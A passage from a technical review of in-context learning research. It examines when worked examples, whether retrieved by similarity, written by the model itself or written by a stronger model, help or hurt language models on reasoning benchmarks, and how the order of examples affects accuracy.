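Whether the two problems are compatible depends on how generally we describe the method. "Halve the hypotenuse" fails on the new question. But in both problems, a leg of one right triangle is the hypotenuse of a smaller triangle with the same angles, so we can find the answer by multiplying by the same ratio twice. In the example this gives 24 × ½ × ½ = 6. In the new question the ratio is 80/100, which gives 100 × ⅘ × ⅘ = 64. The dataset offers similar triangles as an alternative solution. Compatibility therefore also depends partly on the model reading the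 example, since a model that grasped the general idea could learn from the same example that misleads a model copying the 1:2 ratio.

*MathNet* (2026), a collection of problems for testing mathematical reasoning and retrieval, distinguishes three ways two problems can be related. They show *invariance* if they are the same problem in different notation, *resonance* if the same idea or proof strategy works for both, and *affinity* if they only share a theme. The triangle problems have at least some resonance, but a high cosine similarity isn't enough to show that, because problems that share only a theme can also score highly.

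Some newer methods compare solutions instead of questions. *SALA* (2026) describes each solution as a sequence of operations and aligns the sequences by meaning. Earlier methods that it cites use learned reasoning skills or graphs of the steps. A new question has no solution yet, so one of these earlier methods has a model generate a line of reasoning and uses that to search for examples. If the generated reasoning takes the wrong approach, the search may well return examples that share the mistake.

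### When the examples are long reasoning traces

*From Harm to Help* tests retrieval with examples that should be much better than textbook solutions. Their rationales are reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, the long thinking it writes before an answer. For each test question, the researchers retrieved up to three examples with the most similar questions from a collection of 114,000 solved problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They tested five models. Three were Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the other two, with 7 and 32 billion, had been trained on R1's traces.

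Every model was less accurate with examples than without them on both tests, and accuracy fell further with each added example. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three. AIME has only 30 questions, so a 6-point drop is about two questions and a 35-point drop is ten or eleven. The sizes of these drops are therefore imprecise, but their direction is hard to doubt because all five models declined on both tests.

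The results for the two models trained on R1's traces are the most surprising, because these models had learned to reason in the style of the examples and the examples answered closely related questions. If reading examples worked like further training, it would be hard to find better training data than these examples. Evidently, a familiar style of reasoning is not enough to make an example useful.

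#### Two ways to go wrong

*From Harm to Help* attributes the damage to two failures, which it illustrates with selected cases. One is copying from an example that only looks similar to the target question. In a chemistry case, the example follows a chain of compounds from an alkene to a carboxylic acid. The target question also describes a series of compounds, but the model has to identify them from their spectra. The model concluded that the starting compound must be an alkyl halide, as if this were another standard chain of reactions, and ignored an infrared signal that pointed to a different kind of compound.

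Another case is less convincing. The target question is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The example uses the same digits to make two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, and it splits the digits into groups that each add up to about 18. The model then claimed that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18, which the researchers treat as a copied mistake.

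The claim is true, though. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, because the total is, so it can only be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require one group of four digits to add up to 7, but the four smallest digits add up to 10, so the difference must be 0. The model may still have copied the claim without proving it, or forgotten that the last digit must be even.

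In the other kind of failure, the model doesn't use a method that would have worked. One example calculates how far an unstable particle travels by finding its lifetime at rest, lengthening that lifetime to account for the particle's speed, and multiplying by the speed. The target question needs the same three steps, but the model skipped the second, so its distance was too short.

To find out where the harm occurs, the researchers split the model's work into thinking $z$ and an answer $y$, given a question $x$ and examples $D$:

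$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

An example can harm either the model's thinking or its final answer. In one test, the model did its thinking with an example in the prompt, and the researchers then removed the example before the model answered. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, which shows that the example had interfered with the final answer. But accuracy was still lower than with no example at all, so the example had also made the thinking worse.

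### Turning an example into advice

This led the researchers to a method called Insight-to-Solve, or I2S, which retrieves a single example and works in stages.

1. The model compares the example's question with the new one and lists what they share and where they differ, without solving anything.
2. It reads the example's reasoning alongside that comparison, and writes down only the strategies likely to carry over.
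3. It solves the new question with the help of these notes. The example's reasoning is no longer in the prompt, so the model can't copy from it.

An extended version, I2S+, then has the model look for a flaw in its reasoning, review several proposed corrections and apply the best one. The model does this for up to three rounds.

| Model | Test | No examples | I2S | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 42.00 | 48.00 | 51.33 |
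| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | 50.00 | 54.00 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 35.96 | 41.32 | 42.65 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA Diamond | 51.26 | 53.30 | 55.16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GPQA Diamond | 59.50 | 59.60 | 63.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA Diamond | 38.99 | 40.30 | 42.42 |

Each score is an average of five runs. On AIME, I2S gains between one and two questions per run, and I2S+ gains two or three. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 improved the most, rising from 34% to 48% with I2S, or about four questions. Averaging evens out the randomness in a model's responses, but every run uses the same 30 AIME questions. The I2S+ scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the best result from three rounds of refinement for that model and test.

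I2S also uses more computation than answering directly, and extra computation can improve a model's answers even without examples. The researchers compared I2S with majority voting, where a model solves a question several times and gives its most common answer. I2S beat a vote of three by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, which is less than one question, and by at most 0.2 points on GPQA. A vote of 32, which they consider roughly comparable to I2S+ in computation, beat I2S+ on AIME for all three models and lost on GPQA for two of the three. So I2S prevents the harm that raw traces cause, but there is little evidence that the examples help these models much more than extra attempts would. Running the same stages with an unrelated example would show how much the retrieved one contributes.

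### Why the same kind of model gains in one test and loses in another

Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models, including Qwen3, tend to improve with more worked examples, but *From Harm to Help* found that they get worse. The two tests differ in at least four ways.

| | *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* | *From Harm to Help* |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 16 to 128, about 800 tokens each in geometry | 1 to 3, about 7,000 tokens each on AIME |
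| Test questions | School competition problems and detective stories | AIME 2025 and graduate-level science |
| Choice of examples | One set for all questions | The most similar, for each question |
| Comparison | 16 examples | No examples |

The baseline matters most, because accuracy could fall with the first few examples and still rise from 16 examples to 128. Retrieving similar examples probably contributes too, since Chung and colleagues also found that they were a poor choice for Qwen3 on reasoning tasks. But *From Harm to Help* doesn't test randomly chosen traces, so we can't tell how much of the decline it reports comes from similarity and how much would come from any long trace.

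Total prompt length is a poor explanation, since three AIME examples take up about as much room as 26 geometry examples. The length of each example could matter more. An R1 trace may try several approaches, leaving the reader to work out which was useful, whereas a textbook solution presents only one.

Long examples can also leave the model too little room to think. The researchers list a maximum context of 32,000 tokens. If that limit applied to the tests with three examples, an average AIME prompt would have left about 11,000 tokens for the model to think and answer, and the longest traces would have left almost none. This may explain part of the 35-point drop, and why scores fell less on GPQA, where the traces are about half as long. It is less likely to explain the drop with a single example, which leaves about 25,000 tokens.

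An example may be less likely to help with harder questions. Many school geometry problems use the same few theorems, so a set of 128 examples is likely to include a relevant one. An AIME problem often depends on one unusual idea, and a similar-looking problem may depend on a different idea.

### Choosing examples by what they do

We can also measure how much each example helps instead of guessing from its wording. Wan, Zhou and colleagues did this in *From Few to Many* (2025), using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The examples were solutions Gemini had written itself. The researchers measured the model's accuracy with many random subsets of these examples, then fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from which examples are present. The slope of this statistical model for each example estimates how much adding it helps.

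A few examples accounted for much of the benefit. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best examples worked almost as well as all 42. On a task about naming shapes, about 10 of the best worked at least as well as 30 of the worst. So if many-shot accuracy rises as random examples are added, the model may be learning gradually from all of them, or a longer prompt may be more likely to include the few that help.

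Wan and colleagues then built BRIDGE, a method that searches directly for the best subset of examples. It tests 32 subsets in each round, with some preference for small ones. The model then rewrites its solutions with the chosen examples in the prompt, and the search starts again. Over 16 tasks, average accuracy was 79.6% with all the correctly solved examples, 82.1% after one search, and 87.1% at its peak after two rounds of searching and rewriting.

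Selecting examples by similarity did no better than using all of them. Retrieving the 10 nearest examples for each question gave 78.6%, and retrieving 25 gave 78.4%. Using all the examples but placing the most similar last, next to the question, gave 79.1%. The unfavourable order that Chung and colleagues used is therefore probably not the only reason similar examples performed worse than expected.

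After one search, the advantage of choosing examples by measured benefit comes mostly from a single task, in which the model tracks seven objects as people swap them. Two chosen examples produced 95.8% accuracy on this task, against 62.3% for the full set of 58. Across the other fifteen tasks, accuracy averaged 81.2% with the chosen examples, 80.8% with the full set, and 79.8% with the 10 nearest. So on most tasks, choosing by measured benefit helped only a little before the model rewrote its solutions. In the swapping task, the search picked its two examples from the same 58, so most of the others lowered accuracy, even though every one of them reached the right answer on the same kind of puzzle.

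### Examples from a different subject

If the method matters more than the wording, an example from another subject might help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested this on 12 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, taking examples from one reasoning benchmark and questions from another. The largest gains were on Logical Deduction, where the model works out the order of several objects from clues. The table gives the change in accuracy for Google's Gemma 3 models with examples retrieved by embedding, compared with no examples.

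| Source of the examples | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (proofs from stated rules) | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| ProntoQA (artificial chains of deduction) | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| FOLIO (formal logic in plain English) | −2.3 | +4.7 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |

Gains on other tasks were usually smaller. On GSM8K questions, examples from logic benchmarks changed the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy by half a point at most. Finding similar examples by shared words or by embeddings made little difference overall, with average accuracies of 66.7% and 66.6%. However, shared words did far worse in some cases, such as a 28-point loss for the smallest Gemma model on ProntoQA.

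Liu and colleagues conclude that a model must exceed a certain size, an "absorption threshold", before it can reliably use examples from elsewhere. Larger models did benefit more often, but the correlation between a model's size and how steadily it improved with more examples was only 0.21. Size explains about 4% of the variation, which suggests a weak trend more than a threshold.

They also argue that the examples help by repairing the structure of the model's reasoning. To show this, they collected Logical Deduction questions that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model got wrong without examples and right with them, and had another model classify the shape of each chain of inference. The examples that fixed these answers mostly had a few simple shapes. But retrieval tended to return examples with those shapes anyway, and the analysis leaves out questions that the model got right without examples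 and wrong with them. When Cheng and colleagues counted changes in both directions for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the numbers were nearly equal.

The study doesn't include a comparison with random examples from the other benchmark, so it can't show whether the retrieved examples were more useful than random ones. The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that they were, because school arithmetic helped the largest model with ordering puzzles as much as formal logic did. Part of the gain probably comes from something that almost any worked example provides, such as a reminder to write out every step.

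## Examples the model can follow

The rationale in a worked example can come from the dataset, the target model or a stronger model. Chung and colleagues argue that the source matters because a model can only learn from reasoning it can follow, a principle they call ease of understanding.

Chung and colleagues propose a "zone of understandable reasoning" for models, by analogy with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. A child might be able to add fractions alone, do long division only when a teacher prompts her, and not yet do algebra even with help. Long division is in her zone, so under Vygotsky's theory that is what she should be taught. Similarly, an expert's solution may be better mathematics than the model's own, but it will teach the model less if its style or method is too unfamiliar.

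### Whose solutions help most

To test the principle, Chung and colleagues had models attempt each training problem ten times, with enough randomness that the attempts differed. They then built three kinds of example set: attempts with correct final answers, attempts with wrong final answers, and the first attempt at each problem, whether right or wrong. The Qwen3 models made too few wrong attempts to fill a set, so the researchers used their first attempts instead. They compared these sets with the dataset rationales and, for the weaker models, with rationales written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

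They report that self-generated examples consistently beat both alternatives. The table shows averages from their repeat runs over five random orders. The longest prompts have 128 examples for number theory and 90 for geometry.

| Target model and task | Who wrote the rationales | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Dataset | 86.33 | 88.07 | 88.85 | 91.19 |
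| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Itself (first attempts) | 89.33 | 92.19 | 93.30 | 94.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Dataset | 83.48 | 85.19 | 88.04 | 86.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Itself (first attempts) | 83.63 | 87.41 | 91.08 | 88.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Stronger model | 86.26 | 89.55 | 88.19 | 81.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Dataset | 23.55 | 22.21 | 25.97 | 32.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Itself (wrong answers) | 35.57 | 35.91 | 35.61 | 36.12 |
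| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Stronger model | 33.53 | 34.28 | 35.61 | 33.48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Dataset | 58.37 | 59.00 | 57.70 | 57.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Itself (wrong answers) | 61.05 | 59.67 | 60.75 | 59.46 |

A model's own examples beat the dataset's in every comparison. The biggest difference is for Llama 3.1 8B. With 16 examples, it scored 35.57% after reading its own failed attempts and 23.55% after reading the dataset's correct solutions. Some of those failed attempts may have had correct answers that strict scoring rejected. Even so, this result is hard to explain if models mainly use the final answers in their examples.

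It's less clear that Llama learned anything from its own examples. Its score hardly changed between 16 examples and 90, although it should have risen if Llama was learning from them. The order of the examples also affected the score much more with dataset rationales (a standard deviation of 3.6 to 8.1 points) than with Llama's own (0.7 to 1.6). One explanation is that the dataset's rationales disrupt Llama while its own have no effect. A score with no examples would settle this, but the repeat runs don't include one.

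Llama also kept most of its gain when the stronger Qwen model wrote the examples. With 16 of them, it scored 33.53%, a gain of ten points, compared with twelve from its own examples. So whether a model or a person wrote the solutions may matter more than which model did. This fits the results in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), where model-written rationales generally beat human-written ones on three Claude models, in prompts of 3 to 300 examples.

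### Two claims that the repeat runs don't support

According to Chung and colleagues, self-generated examples have less of an advantage for more capable models, because those models can also follow the dataset's solutions. They cite a smaller gain for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B. In the repeat runs, however, the larger model gained more at every prompt size, even though it had less room to improve. It scored 3.0 to 4.5 points higher with its own examples than with the dataset's, compared with 0.2 to 3.0 points higher for Qwen3-8B. With 128 examples, switching to self-generated solutions removed 37% of the larger model's errors and 12% of the smaller model's. Llama 3.1 8B did gain more than Qwen2.5-14B, as the claim predicts, but those two models differ in many ways besides ability.

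The claim that a model's own examples beat a stronger model's is also doubtful. Qwen3-8B scored 2.6 points higher with 16 examples by Qwen3-14B than with 16 of its own, and 2.1 points higher with 32. It scored 2.9 points lower with 64 and 7.4 points lower with 128, where Qwen3-14B's examples also did worse than the dataset's. If Qwen3-14B's examples were simply harder to follow, they should have been worse from the start. The two models also belong to the same family and presumably write alike, so unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Something seems to go wrong as these examples accumulate, but the cause isn't clear from the results.

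Chung and colleagues don't apply the principle consistently either. In their later experiments on ordering, they go back to the dataset's rationales, partly to avoid "incorrect or low-quality generated rationales".

The teaching analogy has a problem too. A problem that a model solved without help is outside its zone of proximal development, because the model can already do it. In a set of the model's own first attempts, only the questions come from outside the model, and the attempts aren't even marked as correct or incorrect. Yet Qwen3-14B improved by 5.1 points when the prompt grew from 16 to 128 of its own first attempts, about the same as the 4.9 points it gained from more dataset solutions. The improvement can't have come from methods that Qwen3-14B was unable to produce. Perhaps seeing many questions of one kind, each answered in a similar way, makes the model apply what it knows more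 consistently.

### Reinforced ICL

Researchers were letting models write their own examples well before this argument about understanding. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Reinforced ICL (in-context learning). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote several rationales for each training problem, and the researchers used those that reached the known answer as examples. They did this because good human solutions to hard problems are expensive.

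On MATH-500, accuracy with Gemini's own solutions levelled off at about 25 examples, roughly five points above accuracy with human solutions. Accuracy with human solutions peaked at about 125 examples and then fell. On the graduate science questions of GPQA, Gemini's rationales seemed to help more than human ones up to 25 examples and about equally after that. They consistently beat a prompt with no examples, which scored 38.8%.

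Agarwal and colleagues then removed the solutions. Their new prompts listed many unsolved problems and, in the mathematics tests, ended with four solved ones to show the format. On MATH-500, these prompts worked as well as or better than prompts that included a human-written solution to every problem. A list of unsolved problems contains no reasoning to follow, so ease of understanding can't explain this result. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the problems help the model locate knowledge it already has.

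Adding solutions did help on other tasks. On eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, average accuracy was 72.1% with three human-written examples, 77.1% with unsolved problems and 83% with Gemini's own solutions. With at least 25 MATH problems, Gemini's solutions also helped it more on GSM8K than the unsolved problems did.

### Self-generated examples against none

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that contain worked examples with prompts that contain none. The researchers tested three models on GSM8K: Mathstral-7B, which is tuned for mathematical reasoning, and the more general Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model attempted the 7,500 training problems, and the researchers kept its correct solutions. They then built prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen examples and averaged the results over ten runs.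 The table shows the best score for each source of examples.

| Model | Dataset examples | Self-generated examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 74.2 | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6 | 91.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 84.4 | 81.4 |

Self-generated examples beat the dataset's by 4 to 11 points, which agrees with Chung and colleagues. But self-generated examples were barely better than no examples. On 1,319 questions, Mathstral lost about 8 correct answers with its own examples and Qwen2.5 gained about 9. Llama gained about 40, but only with 16 examples. With fewer, it stayed within 0.6 points of its score without any. Comparing the best scores also favors self-generated examples, because the researchers tried ten versions of the prompt with them and only two without examples.

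The dataset's examples hurt Mathstral's scores a lot, while Mathstral's own examples hurt them very little. This supports the suspicion that Llama's own examples did much better than the dataset's rationales on geometry mostly because they didn't hurt its scores.

Pushkin and colleagues explain the harm as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example guides the model towards reasoning in steps, but it also gives the model a style and format to imitate. A model that already reasons in steps is distracted without much benefit. Their results for Qwen2.5 fit this explanation well. It scored 87.6% with four dataset examples, but 82.8% when the prompt also told it to write its answer in the dataset's format. The examples came from the same source in both cases, so the format instruction seems to have lowered the score by almost five points. Mathstral, however, scored about one point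 higher with the instruction.

(Their text puts Qwen2.5's best score with dataset examples at 83.4%, but the results table has 87.6%. On the table's figure, dataset examples cost Qwen2.5 only one point against a prompt containing nothing but the problem.)

They also found a clear case of a format effect that looks like learning. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, and one of their scoring methods looked for that pattern. Without the format instruction, Qwen2.5's accuracy under this method rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with sixteen. When they kept the same solutions but asked the model to state each final answer as a number, accuracy was 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen. Qwen2.5 could already solve most of the problems with one example, and the extra examples only taught it the answer format.

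#### When a model's own style is the problem

For Llama 3.1 8B, familiar examples are not the most useful. When it gets only a problem, it sometimes writes an answer first and justifies it afterwards. In one problem, one liter spills from 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water, and the rest is mixed with 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 9 × ⅔ + 15 × ⅗ = 15 liters of water. Llama first answered 16, then correctly calculated 15, but subtracted the spilled liter a second time and eventually returned to 16.

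Llama's correct solutions in this free style produced scores of 72.8% to 77.7% when used as examples, below the best dataset examples at every prompt size. They should have been the easiest for Llama to follow, since they are what it writes when nobody tells it how to write. When Llama instead wrote its examples after the phrase "Let's think step by step", they produced 81.1% to 84.4%. Both sets came from Llama and had correct answers, but they differed in how well the solutions were reasoned. A model can therefore write examples that are entirely familiar to it but not very good.

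### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found a similar problem on other tasks. They compared handwritten examples with self-generated ones that reached the correct answer. The self-generated examples mostly worked better in mathematics. But on DROP, a test that requires counting and arithmetic over the facts in a paragraph, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.19 with handwritten examples, 74.68 with none, and 72.73 with its own.

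Ye and colleagues distrust rationales that reach the right answer by a faulty method. In the baker problem from the start of this report, four trays of 6 rolls minus 9 sold leaves 15, but 6 + 9 is also 15. A model that added those two numbers would get the right answer, and its rationale would pass the filter.

Their remedy is to test each rationale's method on other problems. A language model turns the rationale into a short program, replaces the numbers with those of a similar problem, and runs it. For the train with 3 carriages of 20 seats and 48 passengers, multiplying and subtracting gives 12, which is right. Adding 20 and 48 gives 68, so a rationale that does this fails. They ran each program on three similar problems by default and kept the rationales that succeeded often enough. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on DROP to 80.54, although the filter discarded about two thirds of the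 training examples.

Better filtering explains only part of the improvement, because the new examples also include the program. When Ye and colleagues added programs but kept the old filter, the DROP score was already 79.24. The filter contributed more on the hardest version of some altered GSM8K problems. Scores there were 58.12 with ordinary self-generated examples, 62.10 with programs, and 65.28 with programs and the new filter. On these problems, examples helped when their method carried over to other problems, which was not true of every example a model wrote.

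The measured gain from examples also depends on the zero-shot baseline. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, Ye and colleagues report 91.58% with self-generated examples, and Pushkin and colleagues report 91.6%. Without examples, using prompts that asked for a chain of thought, the scores were 81.88% and 90.9% respectively. Self-generated examples therefore appear to add about ten points in one paper and less than one in the other. The most likely reason is that the two groups prompted for or extracted answers differently.

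### Which questions examples can help with

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, apply Vygotsky's idea more literally. Their zones contain the questions a model has to answer, whereas the principle of ease of understanding concerns the examples it reads. Let $F$ score an answer, let $\tau$ be the score an acceptable answer must exceed, and let $y^{\varnothing}$ and $y^{c}$ be the model's answers to question $x$ without examples and with a set of examples $c$. The three zones are

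$$Z_{\text{solved}} = \{x : F(y^{\varnothing}) > \tau\}$$

$$Z_{\text{helped}} = \{x : F(y^{\varnothing}) < \tau,\ F(y^{c}) > \tau\}$$

$$Z_{\text{out of reach}} = \{x : F(y^{\varnothing}) < \tau,\ F(y^{c}) < \tau\}$$

The middle one is the model's zone of proximal development. Its size depends on the examples, and Cui and Sachan wanted to know what the best possible examples could do. For each question they collected candidates with similar questions or similar answers, then added as many dissimilar ones. They chose eight greedily. At each step they added the candidate that most increased the probability of the correct answer $y$:

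$$c_i = \arg\max_{c}\ P(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, c, x)$$

Choosing the best-case examples requires knowing the answer, so nobody could do it in practice, but it indicates roughly how much better examples could help. The tests covered eight Llama models on GSM8K and on EZStance, where the task is to decide whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something. With the best-case examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B did about as well on GSM8K as the 70-billion-parameter models. Choosing examples by similarity gave scores about 20 points below the best case on average across the two tests.

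Some of that potential is probably an illusion. EZStance has only three possible answers, and eight examples that all have the right label may simply push the model towards it. On GSM8K, almost any change to a prompt flips some answers, and a search that uses the correct answer to choose examples will favor changes that happen to make the model's answer right. Running the same search over irrelevant text would show how many questions it appears to help even without useful examples.

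#### Harm to questions already solved

A model can also get a question right without examples and wrong with them. Cui and Sachan left such questions in the solved zone but counted them separately when the examples were chosen by similarity. These losses reached 14 points on GSM8K and 18 on EZStance. For Llama 3 70B, the losses were larger than the gains.

Educational psychologists see a similar pattern in people, which they call the expertise reversal effect. Worked examples help novices, but they help less as learners gain skill and can even hinder them. The usual explanation is that an expert has to reconcile the written steps with a method she already knows, which takes effort and teaches her nothing. Mathstral fits this pattern, and so do the strong models that Cheng and colleagues found did best without examples, even when stronger models had written the examples. The reasoning models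 in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* improve with more examples, so they seem not to fit, but we can't be sure without their zero-shot scores.

Cui and Sachan suggest giving examples only for questions likely to need them. They trained a statistical model to predict whether a language model will answer correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \alpha - d + g\,\theta^{c} \cdot \alpha^{c})$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\theta$ describes the language model's skills, $\alpha$ the skills the question needs, and $d$ the question's difficulty. The last term is the extra help from examples, with $g$ set to 1 if the prompt has examples and 0 if it doesn't. The formula doesn't depend on which examples the prompt contains. It still predicted success with the best-case examples fairly well on GSM8K (AUC 0.82) and less well on EZStance (0.66). On GSM8K, it also tended to predict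 more help on questions the model was already closer to solving, as one would expect if examples help with questions just beyond the model's ability.

#### Do different models need different examples?

Cui and Sachan compared pairs of models using the overlap coefficient, $|A \cap B| / \min(|A|, |B|)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two models' sets of questions. On GSM8K, the average overlap was 0.84 for the questions models solved alone and 0.58 for those that examples helped with. On EZStance, the averages were 0.70 and 0.58. Cui and Sachan conclude that each model has its own zone. If so, examples should suit the particular model that reads them.

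Large zones overlap more than small ones even when they are unrelated, so these numbers have to be compared with chance. Suppose examples help one model with 300 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions and another with 400. If the two sets were unrelated, the coefficient would be about 400/1,319, or 0.30. An overlap of 0.58 would then be well above chance but far from complete agreement. The researchers also chose different best-case examples for each model, so some of the disagreement may come from the examples.

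### How to measure whether a model can follow an example

Chung and colleagues infer understanding from who wrote the rationale, without measuring it. But changing the author also changes the length, notation, amount of detail and form of the final answer, and any of these could affect the score.

The simplest direct measure is how well the model can predict the text. Perplexity does this for a text of $M$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_M$:

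$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p(t_j \mid \text{everything before } t_j)\right)$$

A model's perplexity is 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) uses a related measure to choose rationales for training a small model. It compares the small model's perplexity before and after it gets a rationale, and treats a low ratio as a sign that the rationale makes the question easier to understand.

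But a model that can predict a text can't always use it. Agarwal and colleagues found that human-written examples made Gemini better at predicting the human solutions to test problems than its own examples did, even though Gemini's examples often led to more correct answers. Llama's free-style solutions should be very predictable for Llama, yet they made poor examples.

#### Evidence from training

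Training experiments can separate the effects of wording and authorship more clearly. In *Shape of Thought*, models trained on human rationales improved more when the rationales were first paraphrased into wording closer to the model's own. The paraphrases were still based on the human solutions, so the wording itself seems to matter. Models also learned more from model-written rationales with wrong answers than from the original human rationales, which were correct.

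In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar while training reasoning models to think more briefly. On two competitions with 30 problems each, a model trained on 1,000 of its own traces solved 15 and 16 problems, while the same model trained on traces by DeepSeek-R1 solved 13 and 8. When trained only on the traces with correct answers, it solved 13 and 10, but there were just 421 of those, so the smaller number may explain the result.

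But the evidence for self-written traces is weaker than it looks. Another baseline, trained on 1,000 external traces, solved 14 and 15 problems on the two competitions, almost as many as the model trained on its own traces. Before any of this training, the model had solved 22 and 12, so learning from its own traces made it much worse on one of the competitions. That drop was easy to miss when comparing only one set of traces with another.

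#### Testing whether the reader can use the reasoning

Fan and colleagues also have a more direct measure of how much help a model needs. They split a reasoning model's trace into episodes $e_1, e_2, \dots$, each ending roughly where the model stops to check itself. They then give an ordinary model the problem $x$ with more and more of these episodes until it reaches the correct answer $y$:

$$K^* = \min\{k : \text{model}(x, e_1, \dots, e_k) = y\}$$

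If the model succeeds after three episodes, $K^* = 3$. If it succeeds without any, $K^* = 0$ and it had nothing to learn from the trace. Surprisingly, for 68% to 75% of problems, the model could succeed after some number of episodes and then fail after reading more. A model can evidently follow part of an explanation but not the rest, so labeling a whole rationale "understandable" may be too crude.

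Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a similar test to compare whole models. They gave two small models growing portions of 84,000 traces by 12 reasoning models and had them finish the solutions. Each trace's score, called transfer utility, is the small models' average success across these portions, so a trace scores poorly if they succeed only after reading nearly all of it.

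More accurate models tended to write traces that helped the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models but came eleventh in transfer utility. There were exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third in accuracy and first in transfer utility. Still, the strongest available model may not write the best examples.

The rankings of whose traces were most useful hardly depended on which model read them. The two small models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.90, and a somewhat larger model from another developer gave similar rankings. This counts against the idea that examples have to suit one particular model. Some writers' traces may be clearer to every model, which would also explain why Llama did nearly as well with Qwen's geometry solutions as with its own.

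Transfer utility is a limited measure of worked examples because the small model is finishing the same problem that the trace solves, while a worked example has to help with a different problem. One could test for this by showing the target model a worked example and then asking it the same question with different numbers. If the model usually fails the new version on its own but solves it after reading the rationale, it has followed the method well enough to use it.

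One could then sort the dataset's own rationales by this score and build two sets of prompts, one from rationales the model follows well and one from those it follows badly, matched for length and answer format. Because the same kind of author wrote all the rationales, a difference in accuracy on new problems would be much better evidence for the first principle than any comparison between kinds of author.

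## How much the order of examples matters

For the language models of 2021, the order of the examples could decide whether a prompt worked at all. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on telling positive film reviews from negative ones, with the same four labelled reviews in all 24 possible orders. Depending on the order, a model's accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to more than 85%.

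A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. On film reviews, order affected larger models less, but this wasn't true on every task. Giving GPT-2 more examples raised its accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation between orders.

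With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find good orders without any extra labelled data. They had the model generate reviews and label them under each order, then preferred the orders that produced the most even mix of labels. They measured evenness with entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the share of reviews that get label $v$. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 95–5 split has 0.29 bits. For the largest GPT-2, choosing orders this way raised average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%.

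The made-up reviews have no known correct labels, so the method can only detect a model's bias towards one label. Much of the effect of order must therefore have come from this bias rather than from what the model had learned about film reviews. The bias explains only part of the effect, because correcting for it directly raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

### Why the effect fades in classification

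Later models could read far more examples, and shuffling them had less effect. Bertsch and colleagues found that reordering the examples in a classification prompt changed fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with 10. Chung and colleagues also cite *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* for this finding.

But putting all the examples with the same label next to each other still hurt accuracy. When Bertsch and colleagues did this with 1,169 examples on Clinic-150, which sorts users' requests into 151 types, the accuracy of a Llama 2 model fell by 25.7 points. They suggest that a model learns more from an example when it has just read examples with other labels.

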